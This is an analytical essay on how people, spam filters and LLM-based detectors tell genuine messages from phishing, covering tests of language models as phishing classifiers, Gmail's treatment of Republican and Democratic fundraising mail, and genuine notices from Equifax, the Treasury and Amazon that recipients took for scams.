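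Litvak also varied the system prompt and the wording of the question separately, using two Gemini models. A security-minded system prompt raised recall by 32 and 37 percentage points, while a security-minded question raised it by 1 and 11. Two people who ask the same question about the same email may therefore get different answers because their employers configured the assistant differently.

### The Safetility score

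To rank the combinations of model and prompt, Litvak introduced a score called Safetility, where f is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{Safetility} = \text{recall}^2 \times \frac{1}{1 + (f/0.10)^5}$$

GPT-5.2 with the balanced prompt had 81.5% recall and a 22.2% false-positive rate. Recall squared is 0.664. Dividing 0.222 by 0.10 gives 2.22, whose fifth power is about 54, so the fraction is 1/(1 + 54), or 0.018. Multiplying 0.664 by 0.018 gives a Safetility of 1.2%. The best combination in the test was Grok 4.1 Fast with one of the later prompts, at 96.7% recall, 5.0% false positives and a Safetility of 90.7%. None of the six prompts in the table reaches a Safetility of 0.5% on its average figures.

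Safetility is useful for ruling out detectors that have high recall but block a fifth of genuine mail. It is much less useful for choosing among the rest, because it penalises false-positive rates steeply above 10% but very little below. Cutting Grok's false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise its Safetility only from 90.7% to 93.5%. If one email in a thousand is phishing, the same cut would raise precision from about 2% to about 16%. Litvak says that each organisation should replace the 10% threshold with its own, and acknowledges that a test set that is half phishing does not reflect real mail.

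### Comparing two domains

Many phishing emails come from one domain and link to another, so Litvak then wrote prompts that asked the model to compare the sender's domain with the domains of the links and to treat a match as a sign that the email is genuine. Litvak developed the prompts on Gemini models. On Gemini 3 Flash, the simplest version reached 81.8% recall with 1.0% false positives, and a version that also warned against trusting the email's wording reached 88% recall with 0.7% false positives.

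All 11 models then received three prompts of this kind without further changes. The table compares the average of the six general prompts with the best domain prompt for each of five models.

| Model | General prompts: recall | General prompts: false positives | Domain prompt: recall | Domain prompt: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 15.1% | 93.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 11.1% | 96.4% | 7.6% |
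| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% | 51.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 70.2% | 90.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 56.6% | 32.8% | 96.9% | 43.3% |

Litvak picked each model's best prompt by its Safetility on the same 2,000 emails, which inflates the results a little. The gains are still large for most models. The likelihood ratio of a block by GPT-4o-mini rose from about 2 to about 25. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek gained recall but still blocked 43% and 25% of the genuine mail.

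Litvak describes a drawback that I think [sic] is mostly an improvement.

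## Political fundraising emails and Gmail's spam filter

American campaign emails do badly on both kinds of check described so far. Their wording is full of pressure, and the donation link usually leads to a different domain from the sender's, because Republican campaigns collect most of their online gifts through WinRed and Democratic campaigns through ActBlue. Litvak's rule, which treats matching domains as a sign that an email is genuine, would clear hardly any of them. Yet most do come from the committees they name, and some recipients signed up for them.

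Republicans have complained for years that Gmail sends their fundraising emails to spam and lets the Democrats' through. The dispute is over whether Gmail filters emails based on their politics, their wording, or the record of the people who send similar mail.

### How campaigns write

Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organisations during the 2020 US election cycle. They measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three deceive through the way the email appears in the inbox, for example with a "from" line that makes the message seem to continue a conversation. The other three are forms of clickbait, such as sensational claims and false urgency. The median active sender used the deceptive tactics in 5% of its emails and the clickbait tactics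 in 37%.

The "norm" in the title is therefore mostly clickbait, since a typical sender uses the inbox display to deceive in about one email in twenty. But the count covers only tactics for getting people to open an email. Mathur and colleagues also describe deception in the body of emails, such as misleading claims that someone will match a donation. They found campaigns running A/B tests, sending people different versions of an email to see which did better. Campaigns also shared addresses with one another, against their own privacy policies.

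A deadline in a fundraising email may be just hype, but a false promise to multiply a gift deceives donors about what their money will do. An email that makes such a promise is a scam even if a real committee sent it. Nobody in the dispute over Gmail has separated honest campaign emails from deceptive ones, so nobody knows the filter's false-positive rate on honest appeals.

Campaigns were still writing this way in 2026. MPR News' *'Action required,' 'Leadership chose, YOU'* (2026) lists subject lines such as "Please read before deleting" and describes emails that plead, shame the reader or look like a phishing attempt. A voter in Minnesota may hear from candidates in Texas or Florida. Researchers at Virginia Tech gave campaigns made-up email identities and tracked the emails that arrived. Reading everything sent to one account would take 50 hours on average, according to Virginia Tech's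 *Researchers investigate how political campaigns use and abuse email addresses* (2025). Jared Byers, a research associate on the project, told the Augusta Free Press that accounts that had donated received about two and a half times as many emails as those that had not.

In *Hook and Squeeze* (2026), the political scientist Adam Bonica found that the people who respond to Democratic fundraising emails are overwhelmingly elderly and that a small group of them gives most of the money. An 85-year-old in Ohio made more than 7,800 donations totalling over $648,000. A 91-year-old in a senior living facility in Indianapolis gave over 25,000 times, about $10 at a time. Drawing on *New York Times* reporting from 2021, Bonica describes the emails' capital letters and manufactured panic as a sieve that repels wary readers and keeps the vulnerable ones.

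If that is right, some campaigns are scam-like on purpose. The water company sets a deadline because the bill is due, but a fundraiser who has tested twenty subject lines picks the alarming one because it brings in money, the same reason a scammer would pick it. The allegations are contested. Lehmann (2026), in *Democrats Really, Really, Really Don't Want People Investigating Their Scammy Fundraising*, reports that several of the party's top committees threatened legal action over the findings. According to Bonica, *The New York Times* edited the piece for eight months and had the method replicated, then decided not to run it.

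American law leaves most of this to email providers. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 requires an unsubscribe link and prohibits materially misleading sender names and subject lines, but it covers commercial mail, which generally excludes campaign appeals. Slawson (2024) argues in *Political Spam* that even for commercial mail, the Act had little discernible effect on the amount or nature of spam.

### Which campaign emails went to spam in 2020

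Much of the argument about Gmail stems from one experiment. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) opened 102 new email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. They left 66 of the accounts untouched to see how the filters behaved without user feedback.

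In the untouched accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook filtered most emails from both parties, 95.8% of Democratic ones and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails than for Republican ones. Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University had no reason to believe that any of the companies had done this deliberately.

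Some coverage misreported the result. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reported that Gmail was "more than 50% more likely" to mark a Republican email as spam. The rates were 67.6% for Republican emails and 8.2% for Democratic ones, a gap of 59 percentage points and a ratio of about eight. The same mistake turned Outlook's 20-point gap into "20% more likely", when the ratio of the two rates is 1.27. Krebs on Security (2025) later called the paper a "debunked" study by political consultants. Political consultants did not write it, and "debunked" is too strong because critics dispute the interpretation of the numbers, not the numbers themselves.

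Google defines spam as whatever the user does not want, whether or not it is a scam. An honest appeal from a real candidate can be spam to one person and welcome to another. Iqbal and colleagues therefore used the remaining accounts to imitate users with different tastes. They opened every email in one group of accounts, moved everything in the inbox to spam in another, and moved everything in spam to the inbox in a third. Each group had four accounts per email service.

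| What the user did | Democratic mail sent to spam | Republican mail sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved inbox mail to spam, five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved spam to the inbox, five times | 0% | 5.3% |

Opening the emails had almost no effect on Gmail's filtering, but moving them out of the spam folder nearly ended it for both parties. For this reason, Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, told *The Washington Post* that people were taking the findings out of context, in an interview excerpted in Pixel Envy's *U.S. Consulting Firm Targeted Victory Likely Driver of Misguided Spam Filter Bias*. This defence is limited because, as Iqbal and colleagues point out, people rarely look in their spam folders, so a voter whose Republican mail goes there by default is unlikely to start moving it out.

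The researchers also tested whether Republican emails went to spam because of how they were written. They used propensity score matching, a method for making two groups comparable when random assignment isn't possible. A statistical model estimated the probability that each email came from a Republican, based on the email's features. The researchers then paired each Republican email with a Democratic one that had nearly the same probability and discarded any email without a match. In one round, the model used features of form, such as length, reading difficulty, capital letters and number of links. In six more rounds, it used words typical of particular topics, including fundraising. The gap between the parties' spam rates in Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points in every round.

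Iqbal and colleagues concluded that the sender's political affiliation appears to play some role, but their matching does not establish this because it covers only content signals. They left out the sender's server, reasoning that over 80% of each party's mail went through four large mailing services, which a filter would hardly penalise. But a filter can also track the reputation of each campaign's own domain and of every domain its emails link to, and the researchers matched the number of links but not their destinations. Two emails with the same words but different domain reputations would therefore count as a perfect pair. The 40-point gap remains after accounting for wording, and reputation could explain any part of it.

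Some of the paper's own results fit that reading. Gmail tended to mark a larger share of each party's mail as spam in weeks when that party sent more, with a correlation of about 0.45 for both parties. Placement also varied among Democratic presidential candidates. In a four-month test of one address, The Markup (2020) found that Gmail put 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails in the primary inbox but sent more than 90% of Bernie Sanders's and Amy Klobuchar's to the promotions tab. The promotions tab is not the spam folder, but a filter sorting by party would have treated all three alike.

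### The complaints against Google

In October 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent millions of its emails to supporters' spam folders. A Google spokesman told Fortune (2022) that Gmail does not filter by political affiliation and that its filters "reflect users' actions". Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the case and called the RNC's claims "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails*. The judge saw no facts from which to infer hostility or bad faith, but this finding about motive leaves open whether the filter treated the two parties unequally. The RNC appealed.

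Republicans also filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. They argued that filtering one party's mail amounted to an in-kind contribution, a gift of services, to the other. The commission dismissed this complaint too.

### Identical emails with different links

Townhall, a conservative news site, reported that in 2025 the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory ran a more controlled test, sending emails that were identical except for the donation link. The WinRed version went to spam with a warning, and the ActBlue version reached the inbox. Targeted Victory had raised the problem with Google on June 30, and according to PJ Media's *Google Accused of Sending GOP Fundraisers Directly to Spam* (2025), Google at first blamed local settings. On July 22 its support team acknowledged that Gmail was labelling WinRed links "suspicious"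 and showing a red banner.

The two versions had the same text but linked to different domains, so neither the tone nor the offer can explain the result. If the text was an ordinary Republican appeal, the test is slightly favorable to Google, because Gmail delivered that appeal without flagging it when it contained the Democrats' link. Although a link is part of the message, a filter judges its domain by the domain's history in other people's mail, which makes link reputation a provenance signal. The test shows that Gmail rated WinRed's domain as less trustworthy than ActBlue's in the summer of 2025.

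Targeted Victory's test does not show why Gmail treated WinRed and ActBlue differently. Someone at Google might have set the reputation of WinRed's domain by hand for political reasons. Recipients might have reported more WinRed mail as spam, or WinRed's customers might have mailed people who never asked to hear from them. Any of these would produce the same result. Testing the same email with a brand-new donation domain could help narrow down the cause. A new domain has no history, so if Gmail treated it as it treated ActBlue, WinRed's record would be the likely cause. However, filters often distrust new domains too, so a poor result would be hard to interpret.

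On August 28, 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to Google's chief executive. In the letter (FTC, 2025), he cites press reports of the Targeted Victory memo and warns that partisan filtering may be an unfair or deceptive practice, arguing that consumers expect to hear from the candidates they have chosen. The letter contains no measurements of its own. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, replied that the First Amendment bars the government from policing political bias in a private company's editorial decisions.

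### Spam traps, blocklists and link reputation

A week after the letter, Krebs on Security reported another explanation from people who track spam for a living. A spam trap is an email address that nobody uses to send mail or sign up for anything. Mail that arrives there is almost by definition unsolicited, and it usually arrives because the sender bought a list of addresses or scraped them from the web. Trap operators record the domains that appear in the mail, both as senders and in links. Blocklists such as SURBL publish the domains and server addresses that keep turning up in spam, phishing or malware. A mail filter can check every link in an incoming email against such a list and treat the email as more suspicious if it finds a match.

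Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs many spam traps, found that WinRed emails hit them nearly four times as often as ActBlue emails in the last week of July 2025. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, the head of SURBL, said its traps showed the same pattern and that the subject of the mail was irrelevant. Many of SURBL's trap domains appear publicly only in domain registration records, so Dijkxhoorn concluded that senders had harvested the addresses or, more probably, bought them.

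This is the best evidence for an innocent explanation, but it has gaps. The fourfold figure compares the number of hits, and calculating rates would require the total number of emails sent through each platform. If WinRed's customers sent four times as much mail, their lists would be no worse than ActBlue's. Some hits may also come from neglected lists. Many of Koli-Lõks's traps use .com, .net and .org domains that once belonged to someone else, so a campaign with a ten-year-old list could hit them without buying any addresses. The traps also aren't Gmail's. The hits show that a filter that ignored politics could well have rated WinRed's emails lower, but not how Gmail's filter actually rated them.

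Trap hits are evidence that people did not ask for the mail, which is a good reason to put it in the spam folder, but they don't justify the red banner, which warned that a link was potentially unsafe. The relevant evidence for that warning would be stolen money or passwords. According to Townhall, Google's support team offered no evidence for the label. Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* reports that in 2026 some users who followed a link from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee saw a warning that the site had hosted phishing pages before. If it had, that would justify a warning about the domain, though perhaps not on every page it hosts.

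That problem arises because so many senders share one link domain. WinRed tells recipients that the campaigns send the messages and that it does not control their content or recipients. Suppose, hypothetically, that one group of ninety careful campaigns and another of ten careless ones each send 5 million emails a month. Recipients report 0.1% of the careful group's mail and 0.9% of the careless group's mail as spam. The shared domain then has a complaint rate of 0.5%, five times that of the careful campaigns. A filter that relies on the link domain will penalize all hundred campaigns, and the careful ones cannot prevent this by cleaning their own lists.

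ActBlue's customers also share a domain, so sharing alone can't explain the gap, but it may have made the Republican problem harder to escape. *Keep Winning with WinRed* describes how the party created the platform to rival ActBlue and how party leaders pressed candidates to adopt it. Candidates gained a good deal of money by joining, but they also took on a shared reputation.

Some Republicans blame their own side. During an earlier slump in donations, the conservative commentator Erickson spent a week on the phone with party consultants and concluded that poor management of email lists was at fault, though he allowed that some Google employees might also be hostile. A Republican fundraiser quoted in *They Not Like US* described "11000% matches" and emails about social security checks as really dangerous to delivery. Wording can therefore damage a provenance signal after a delay. People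 report emails that annoy them, the reports lower the domain's reputation, and delivery of the domain's next email suffers even if that email is polite.

The gap remained in early 2026. Inbox.GOP, a partisan group, tracked more than 12,000 emails over 90 days, using accounts that it said opened and clicked on both parties' mail equally. Gmail delivered 64% of the Democratic emails to the inbox and 46% of the Republican ones. This method controls for the recipient's behaviour, but not for how millions of other people have responded to mail from each sender's domain.

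### What the filtering cost

*Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, an opinion piece by Buzzetti, argues that mailbox providers hold too much power over campaigns. Its headline gives one figure for the damage, 142,000 lost donations.

An estimate of missing donations depends on which alternative treatment of the emails it uses for comparison. If the alternative is no filtering at all, the total includes gifts from people who got the mail only because a campaign bought their addresses. If the alternative is the treatment that ActBlue's links received, blaming Gmail for the whole difference assumes that the two platforms had equally good records, which is in dispute. In either case, some donors counted as missing may have given anyway, since a supporter who never saw Tuesday's email may well have donated after Thursday's or after a text message.

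The headline doesn't include the value of the lost donations, but we can roughly estimate it if the gifts were small. *Small Campaign Donors*, by Bouton, Cagé and others, covers 340 million US contributions and defines a small donor as someone who gives no committee more than $200 in a two-year cycle. If all 142,000 donations had been for the full $200, the total would be about $28 million. Larger gifts, or later gifts from the same people, would raise it.

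WinRed processed over $565 million in 2025, some $35 million more than in 2023, the previous year without a national election. If the whole $28 million would otherwise have gone to WinRed's customers, the loss would equal about 5% of WinRed's 2025 volume. Growth since 2023 doesn't rule out such a loss, since volume might otherwise have grown faster.

The party's three national committees had made a much larger claim in 2022, telling Fox News that Gmail had cost Republican candidates over $2 billion since 2019. They based this on the North Carolina State study, which covered five months of 2020 and used accounts with no history. Regular donors may have moved earlier appeals out of spam, and after five rounds of doing this in the study, Gmail was filtering only 5.3% of Republican mail. According to a report on the Election Law Blog, people familiar with Google's thinking offered other reasons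 for poor fundraising in 2022, including stale lists and recipients who were tired of being asked. Both they and the consultants who blamed Gmail had an interest in the explanations they gave.

Both figures leave out the losses of donors who regret giving. The Trump campaign and its allies refunded more than $120 million to online donors in 2020, about four times the $28 million above, while the Biden operation refunded $21 million. Fox News' *Trump campaign and allies refund $122M to WinRed donors* attributes many of the refunds to people who said they had not noticed a pre-ticked box that made their gift recur every month or even every week. A donation that a person regrets is income for the campaign but a loss for the person, so when a filter prevents one, the lost income can't simply be counted as a cost of filtering. Bonica's donors in Ohio and Indianapolis might have been better off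 with a stricter filter.

Besides money, Buzzetti's case concerns the control that four companies (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL) have over whether a donation link reaches a supporter, since campaigns have little leverage over them. He accepts that the strongest reply to conservatives is that the filters were reacting to sender behaviour, but says that this doesn't answer the harder question of control. His objection holds even if every spam-trap hit was deserved. A campaign penalised because of other senders' lists needs to be able to find out why and to appeal, but Targeted Victory waited about three weeks for Google just to confirm that there was a label.

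### The Gmail Verified Sender Program

Google's answer is to judge each committee separately. It tried this in a pilot that ran from September 13, 2022 to January 31, 2023, according to its *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) explains that Gmail was to filter a participant's mail using direct feedback from recipients instead of standard spam detection. The RNC, which sued Google during the pilot, had not signed up.

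The permanent version opened on September 8, 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections. Candidates, parties and political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, can enrol. A committee must prove its identity, register the domain it sends from, and authenticate its mail with DKIM and a companion check called SPF. It must also send from a server address that it shares with nobody, which partly solves the neighbour problem. Its spam rate, which Google defines as the share of a sender's messages that recipients mark as spam by hand, must average below 0.3% over any 14 days. According to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails*, a sender that exceeds this limit is suspended for seven days or permanently removed.

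Accounts differ on what a committee gets from verification. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails*, reports that members avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering unless Google suspends them. Two companies that work in email delivery describe a smaller benefit. CaptainDNS, working from Google's documentation, says verification doesn't guarantee placement in the primary inbox or freedom from filtering. Mailgun's *Verified, not invited* says verification is not a bypass and its conditions are what good senders have to do anyway. Users can still block a sender, unsubscribe or report a message.

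Enrolling can push a sender over the complaint limit even if its emails are no less popular than before, because people rarely report an email that is already in their spam folder. Suppose a committee sends a million emails in a fortnight. Gmail puts 600,000 in spam, and readers report 0.5% of the 400,000 that reach the inbox. Those 2,000 complaints are 0.2% of all its mail, which is within the limit. Once the committee enrols, all its mail reaches the inbox. If readers still report 0.5%, there are 5,000 complaints, and the committee is removed from the programme.

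But a committee can also dilute its complaints by sending more email. If it emails 1,000 people thirty times each in a fortnight, 0.3% of the 30,000 messages is 90 complaints. Someone who reports the sender once and then stops seeing its mail adds only one complaint, so close to 9% of the recipients could object before the committee reached the limit. A committee that wrote to each person twice would reach it when 0.6% objected. The limit is therefore strictest for committees that write least often, and most recipients would want the opposite.

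Some Democrats worry about "scam PACs", committees that spend little of what they raise on campaigns. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic digital strategist, called the program "a gift to bad actors" in political fundraising. The fear is reasonable, since the conditions don't exclude such committees. A scam PAC is a real organisation that writes under its own name from its own domain, so it can pass the identity check just as the dishonest investment firm would. The complaint limit stops senders who irritate people, but someone who believes that a gift will save a candidate isn't irritated and doesn't report the email. Donors like Bonica's 91-year-old, who was on her 25,000th donation, keep a committee's spam rate low.

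A better test for this danger would look at how a committee spends its money. US committees report their spending to the FEC, so Google could in principle require that some minimum share go to campaigns. That would also be a provenance signal, because it relies on a record of past conduct, which a committee can't improve by testing subject lines. But even honest new committees spend heavily on finding donors. Any cut-off would also make Google decide which political groups are legitimate, after four years of accusations that it already does so.

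The program should also help settle the older argument. Amanda Elliott, a Republican digital strategist, called it a possible "put-up or shut-up moment", since campaigns may now learn whether their politics or a poor email operation had put them in spam. A fair test would compare enrolled committees from both parties with similar complaint rates. If Republican mail still went to spam more often during the eight weeks before November 3, reputation would be a much less convincing explanation. If the gap disappeared among enrolled senders, list quality would look like the main cause, although lighter filtering could also close a gap caused by politics. Each committee can see only its own complaint rate, so Google would have to publish the comparison.

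## Genuine notices that people and filters took for fraud

Some of the notices that people and software have mistaken for fraud were ones the recipients badly needed, about stolen data or money owed to them. Equifax, the US Treasury and Amazon were behind three of these notices, all authentic and honest.

### Equifax's website for breach victims

In September 2017 the credit reporting agency Equifax disclosed that attackers might have obtained the personal data of 143 million people. According to WGBH (2017), the company set up a new website, equifaxsecurity2017.com, where people could check whether the breach affected them.

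Anyone can register an unused domain with "equifax" in it, so a thief hoping to exploit the breach might have picked the same name that Equifax chose for its site. The domain was too new to have a history for filters to check, and the site had a form for personal data. Krebs on Security (2017) found that the site ran on WordPress, a common publishing program, and that its first registered user was "Edelman", apparently an outside public relations firm. CBS News reported that some browsers flagged the site as phishing soon after the launch, and SecurityWeek reported that some security services did the same.

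These tools had little other information to use. Litvak's domain comparison would also have wrongly flagged an email from Equifax's usual domain that linked to the new one.

Nick Sweeting, a software developer, then registered securityequifax2017.com, with the two words swapped, to show how easily a thief could imitate the site. Equifax's own Twitter account sent people to his site in as many as eight public tweets, starting two days after the company announced the breach, according to Fortune (2017). Sweeting's form did not store what people typed. Another critic bought two domains that differed from the original only by a dash, together costing £30, according to Sophos (2017).

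Many browsers also blocked or flagged Sweeting's copy, so a breach victim could have seen a phishing warning on both sites and been unable to tell from it which was real. Nobody seems to have counted the people who left the real site because of a warning.

Sweeting complained that Equifax had used a domain with no trust attached to it. It could have put the page on its own domain, where outsiders can't create pages. Even if it wanted another firm to build the site, Equifax could have pointed a subdomain (an address ending in its usual domain) at that firm's servers.

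### Stimulus payments in plain envelopes

In spring 2020 the US government sent most adults a pandemic relief payment of up to $1,200. Nearly 4 million people got theirs on a prepaid debit card instead of a paper cheque. The cards came in a plain envelope from "Money Network Cardholder Services", according to the tax agency's May 27 announcement (IRS, 2020).

Few recipients probably knew that name, and many were expecting a cheque. The card had the Visa name on the front and the name of MetaBank, a bank in Nebraska, on the back. A woman in Texas told a local station that she feared a scam because she had to give her Social Security number to an automated system to activate the card, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Zack Stanton, an editor at Politico, nearly threw away a card with $2,400 on it. His name was wrong on both the envelope and the card, according to UPI (2020).

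The recipients themselves, rather than a filter, took the cards for fraud, and most of their reasons were good. Dozens of people in Iowa called the state attorney general's office about the cards. UPI reported that the IRS issued a clarification only after people had said on social media that they had thrown their cards away. Lisa Boscola, a Pennsylvania state senator, assured her Twitter followers that "IT IS NOT A SCAM!", but a scammer could have made the same claim.

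Fox Business' *Junk mail?* reported that MetaBank had received as many as 35,000 requests for replacement cards by June 11, according to the government's inspector general for tax administration. That is about 0.9% of the cards. If each held $1,200, the requests represent about $42 million in delayed payments. The count includes cards lost in other ways but leaves out people who didn't yet know they had thrown theirs away, so the number of discarded cards could be higher or lower.

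The IRS planned to charge $7.50 for each replacement, according to Salon (2020), but then waived the fee. At that price, 35,000 people would have paid about $262,000 in total, largely because of the envelope the government chose.

The government could have marked the card envelopes as coming from the Treasury. It was already sending paper cheques in envelopes with the Treasury as the return address, as International Business Times' *Don't Throw It Away! Coronavirus Stimulus Payments Now Come As Prepaid Cards* pointed out. For a later round of payments, it put the Treasury seal on the card envelopes to stop people throwing them out, according to AARP's *Don’t Toss Out Your Stimulus Payment With the Junk Mail*. A letter sent a week earlier mentioning "Money Network" would also have helped.

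### Refunds from the Amazon Prime settlement

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, to settle the Federal Trade Commission's charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The following week the FTC (2025) told consumers in an alert to do nothing for now, because refunds would be automatic. It added that an unexpected call, text or email from someone claiming to be the FTC or Amazon was "probably a scam".

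Amazon started sending the real payments in November. The alert had announced them but hadn't described what a genuine email would look like. *FTC Prime Subscription Settlement Fund*, a post on the blog MalwareTips, describes the payment as appearing in PayPal under a title much like the post's headline. People who remembered that the FTC would never contact them about the refund were therefore receiving a payment with the FTC's name on it.

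In January 2026, people who had to file a claim received emails and postcards. CBS News reported that they had to reply by July 21 with a signature and the claim ID and PIN from the notice. The deadline later moved to July 27. KPRC, a Houston television station, found that the claim site, SubscriptionMembershipSettlement.com, was often not working (KPRC Click2Houston (2026)).

The FTC (2026) listed "Is it legit?" among the questions consumers were raising about the email, and told them to email the company handling the refunds. It acknowledged that the refund site's address contained neither "Amazon" nor "refund", and the email address it gave was on the same unfamiliar domain. This was a sound check for readers who found the address on the FTC's own website, since the FTC was vouching for the domain. Replying to the notice would not have been, because if the notice were a scam, the reply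 would have gone to the scammer.

The usual advice, to contact the named company through a number or website one already trusts, did not work either. Amazon said on its site that its customer service team couldn't answer questions about the settlement, so AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200* (2026) advised readers not to contact Amazon directly.

The court order behind the refunds gave people some ways to confirm independently that the notices were genuine. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) required Amazon to send notices by post as well as email, get the FTC to approve the wording, and link to the settlement site from its own home page. But it required that link for only 30 days, while people had up to 180 days to return the form.

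The order also gave Amazon little reason to make the notices persuasive. Amazon had to keep making payments until consumers had received $1 billion, but it would get back whatever was left of the $1.5 billion. After the first $1 billion, each person who deleted a notice could save Amazon up to $51, though there is no sign that Amazon made the notices look suspicious on purpose.

By September 2026 Amazon had issued more than $845 million in refunds, according to the FTC's refund page. Suspicion probably explains only part of the shortfall, since people also ignore small sums, forget deadlines or find that they don't qualify. No published figure separates these reasons.

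That month the court approved a revised order that makes the remaining payments automatic and raises the maximum refund to $200. People who received a claim form and never returned it will now be paid if they qualify, according to *Amazon Prime Settlement Deadline Passed* (Levine, 2026), an article on a site that tracks class actions. Automatic payment is a better remedy than a clearer email because nobody has to trust a link to a claim form any more.

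Recipients still have to accept a PayPal or Venmo payment within 30 days or cash a cheque within 60. If Amazon issued a payment before June 25 and the recipient had not accepted it by September 15, Amazon can no longer reissue it. The possible extra $149 is for people who accepted an earlier payment, so someone who mistook the first payment for a scam may lose both.

NewsNation's *Amazon sending out payments in $2.5B Prime settlement* reported that, in the first round of payments, anyone who ignored the email for 15 days would get a cheque in the post instead. Other senders could copy this arrangement, which let a suspicious customer delete the email and lose only some time.

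### What senders can do

Changes of this kind help most when a scammer can't profit from imitating them.

| What the sender does | How it would have helped | Could a scammer do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the page on its own domain | Equifax's site would have had an established reputation, and its staff would have had no unfamiliar name to muddle. | Only by breaking into the domain |
| Prints a well-known name and seal on the envelope | Recipients would have connected the card with the Treasury. | Yes, for the cost of printing |
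| Announces the date, the sender's name and what the message will ask | People would have expected a card from Money Network. | Yes, and the announcement shows what to imitate |
| Leaves out the link and asks people to log in as usual | Prime customers could have found the claim form in their accounts. | Yes, but the message would no longer lead anyone to the scammer |
| Sends the money another way if the person does nothing | Customers who distrusted the first Amazon email still got a cheque. | Yes, but a scammer needs the person to do something |

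Adding a seal to the Treasury's envelopes was worthwhile even though anyone can print one. The main problem was that people threw genuine cards away, and a plastic card in the post is much less likely to be fraudulent than an email because posting millions of fakes is expensive. The same seal at the top of an email is almost no evidence that the email is genuine.

If every bank stopped putting links in its texts, a link in a text claiming to be from a bank would be close to proof of fraud. But each bank benefits when links make it easier for its customers to respond, while the resulting confusion affects all banks' customers. Voluntary advice against links may therefore not be enough. Senders can also make their origin easier to check, for example by registering with phone carriers before they text customers.

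### The phishing report that took itch.io offline

People who threw away their Treasury cards could get new ones. A false positive does wider damage when it reaches a company that can take a whole website offline, as happened in December 2024 to itch.io, an online marketplace for independent video games.

The toy company Funko used a firm called BrandShield to look for misuse of its brand online. According to TechPowerUp, BrandShield's automated system flagged an apparent phishing attempt on an itch.io subdomain. BrandShield notified itch.io and iwantmyname, itch.io's domain registrar. Know Your Meme adds that Linode, which hosted the site, also received a report.

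itch.io took the page down as soon as it got the notice, it said in a statement quoted by Game World Observer, and it emailed a confirmation. That email apparently went unread. The registrar disabled the entire domain on the night of December 8, and the site was unreachable by name for around eight hours, until someone at iwantmyname dealt with itch.io's messages the next morning. Its servers ran normally throughout. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* notes that visitors who typed the site's numerical address could still use it.

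A person could have stopped this at several points. For example, someone at BrandShield could have checked, before reporting the page, whether it was trying to get money or passwords from anyone. Techdirt argues that neither label in the report, "fraud" or "phishing", seems to have applied, and suggests that the labels may have contributed to the shutdown. A complaint that a page misuses a brand is usually a dispute between two companies, while a phishing report suggests that visitors are currently being robbed.

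BrandShield could also have given itch.io time to respond before it went to the registrar. A marketplace can delete one page, but a registrar controls only the domain name, and disabling that affects every page on the site. Funko said that BrandShield had asked for the removal of only the page. That may be true, but the registrar had no way to remove a single page.

The registrar had the last chance to prevent the shutdown. Anyone there who had read itch.io's reply or opened the reported address would have found that the page was gone. By then, disabling the domain protected nobody. It would have been hard to justify even if the page had been phishing, because the other developers on the site lose their sales whether the flag is right or wrong.

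Funko and BrandShield later blamed the registrar, while itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, blamed BrandShield's "bogus" report, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline*. They could all be partly right, since BrandShield may have assumed the registrar would check the report, and the registrar may have assumed BrandShield already had.

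### Asking the company whether it sent the message

Someone who doubts a message can also ask the company named in it. In 2025, more than 360,000 customers asked Amazon's customer service, "Is this message from Amazon real?" In September 2026, the company began letting US customers ask Alexa for Shopping, its AI shopping assistant, the same question.

The customer describes the message, and the tool compares its sender, content, timing and format with Amazon's record of the messages it has sent. According to Amazon, the tool then gives one of three answers: the message is from Amazon, it doesn't appear to match anything Amazon sent, or the tool can't tell. Amazon says it confirms a message only when it is completely certain.

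Checking a message against Amazon's records makes its wording much less important. A genuine delivery warning can be very urgent and still pass if Amazon has a record of sending it, whereas even a perfect forgery fails if there is none. The check also works for phone calls. Abigail Bishop, Amazon's head of scam prevention, told KSL's *Amazon launches AI tool to help customers spot fake messages* that a scammer can make Amazon's number appear on the customer's screen, but the records will show that nobody at Amazon placed the call.

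KSL also spoke to Renee Stevens, whose account a thief had used to order a $2,000 laptop. She found out from an Amazon alert telling her to change her passwords, an instruction also typical of phishing emails. If she had deleted the alert, the thief would have had more time to use her account.

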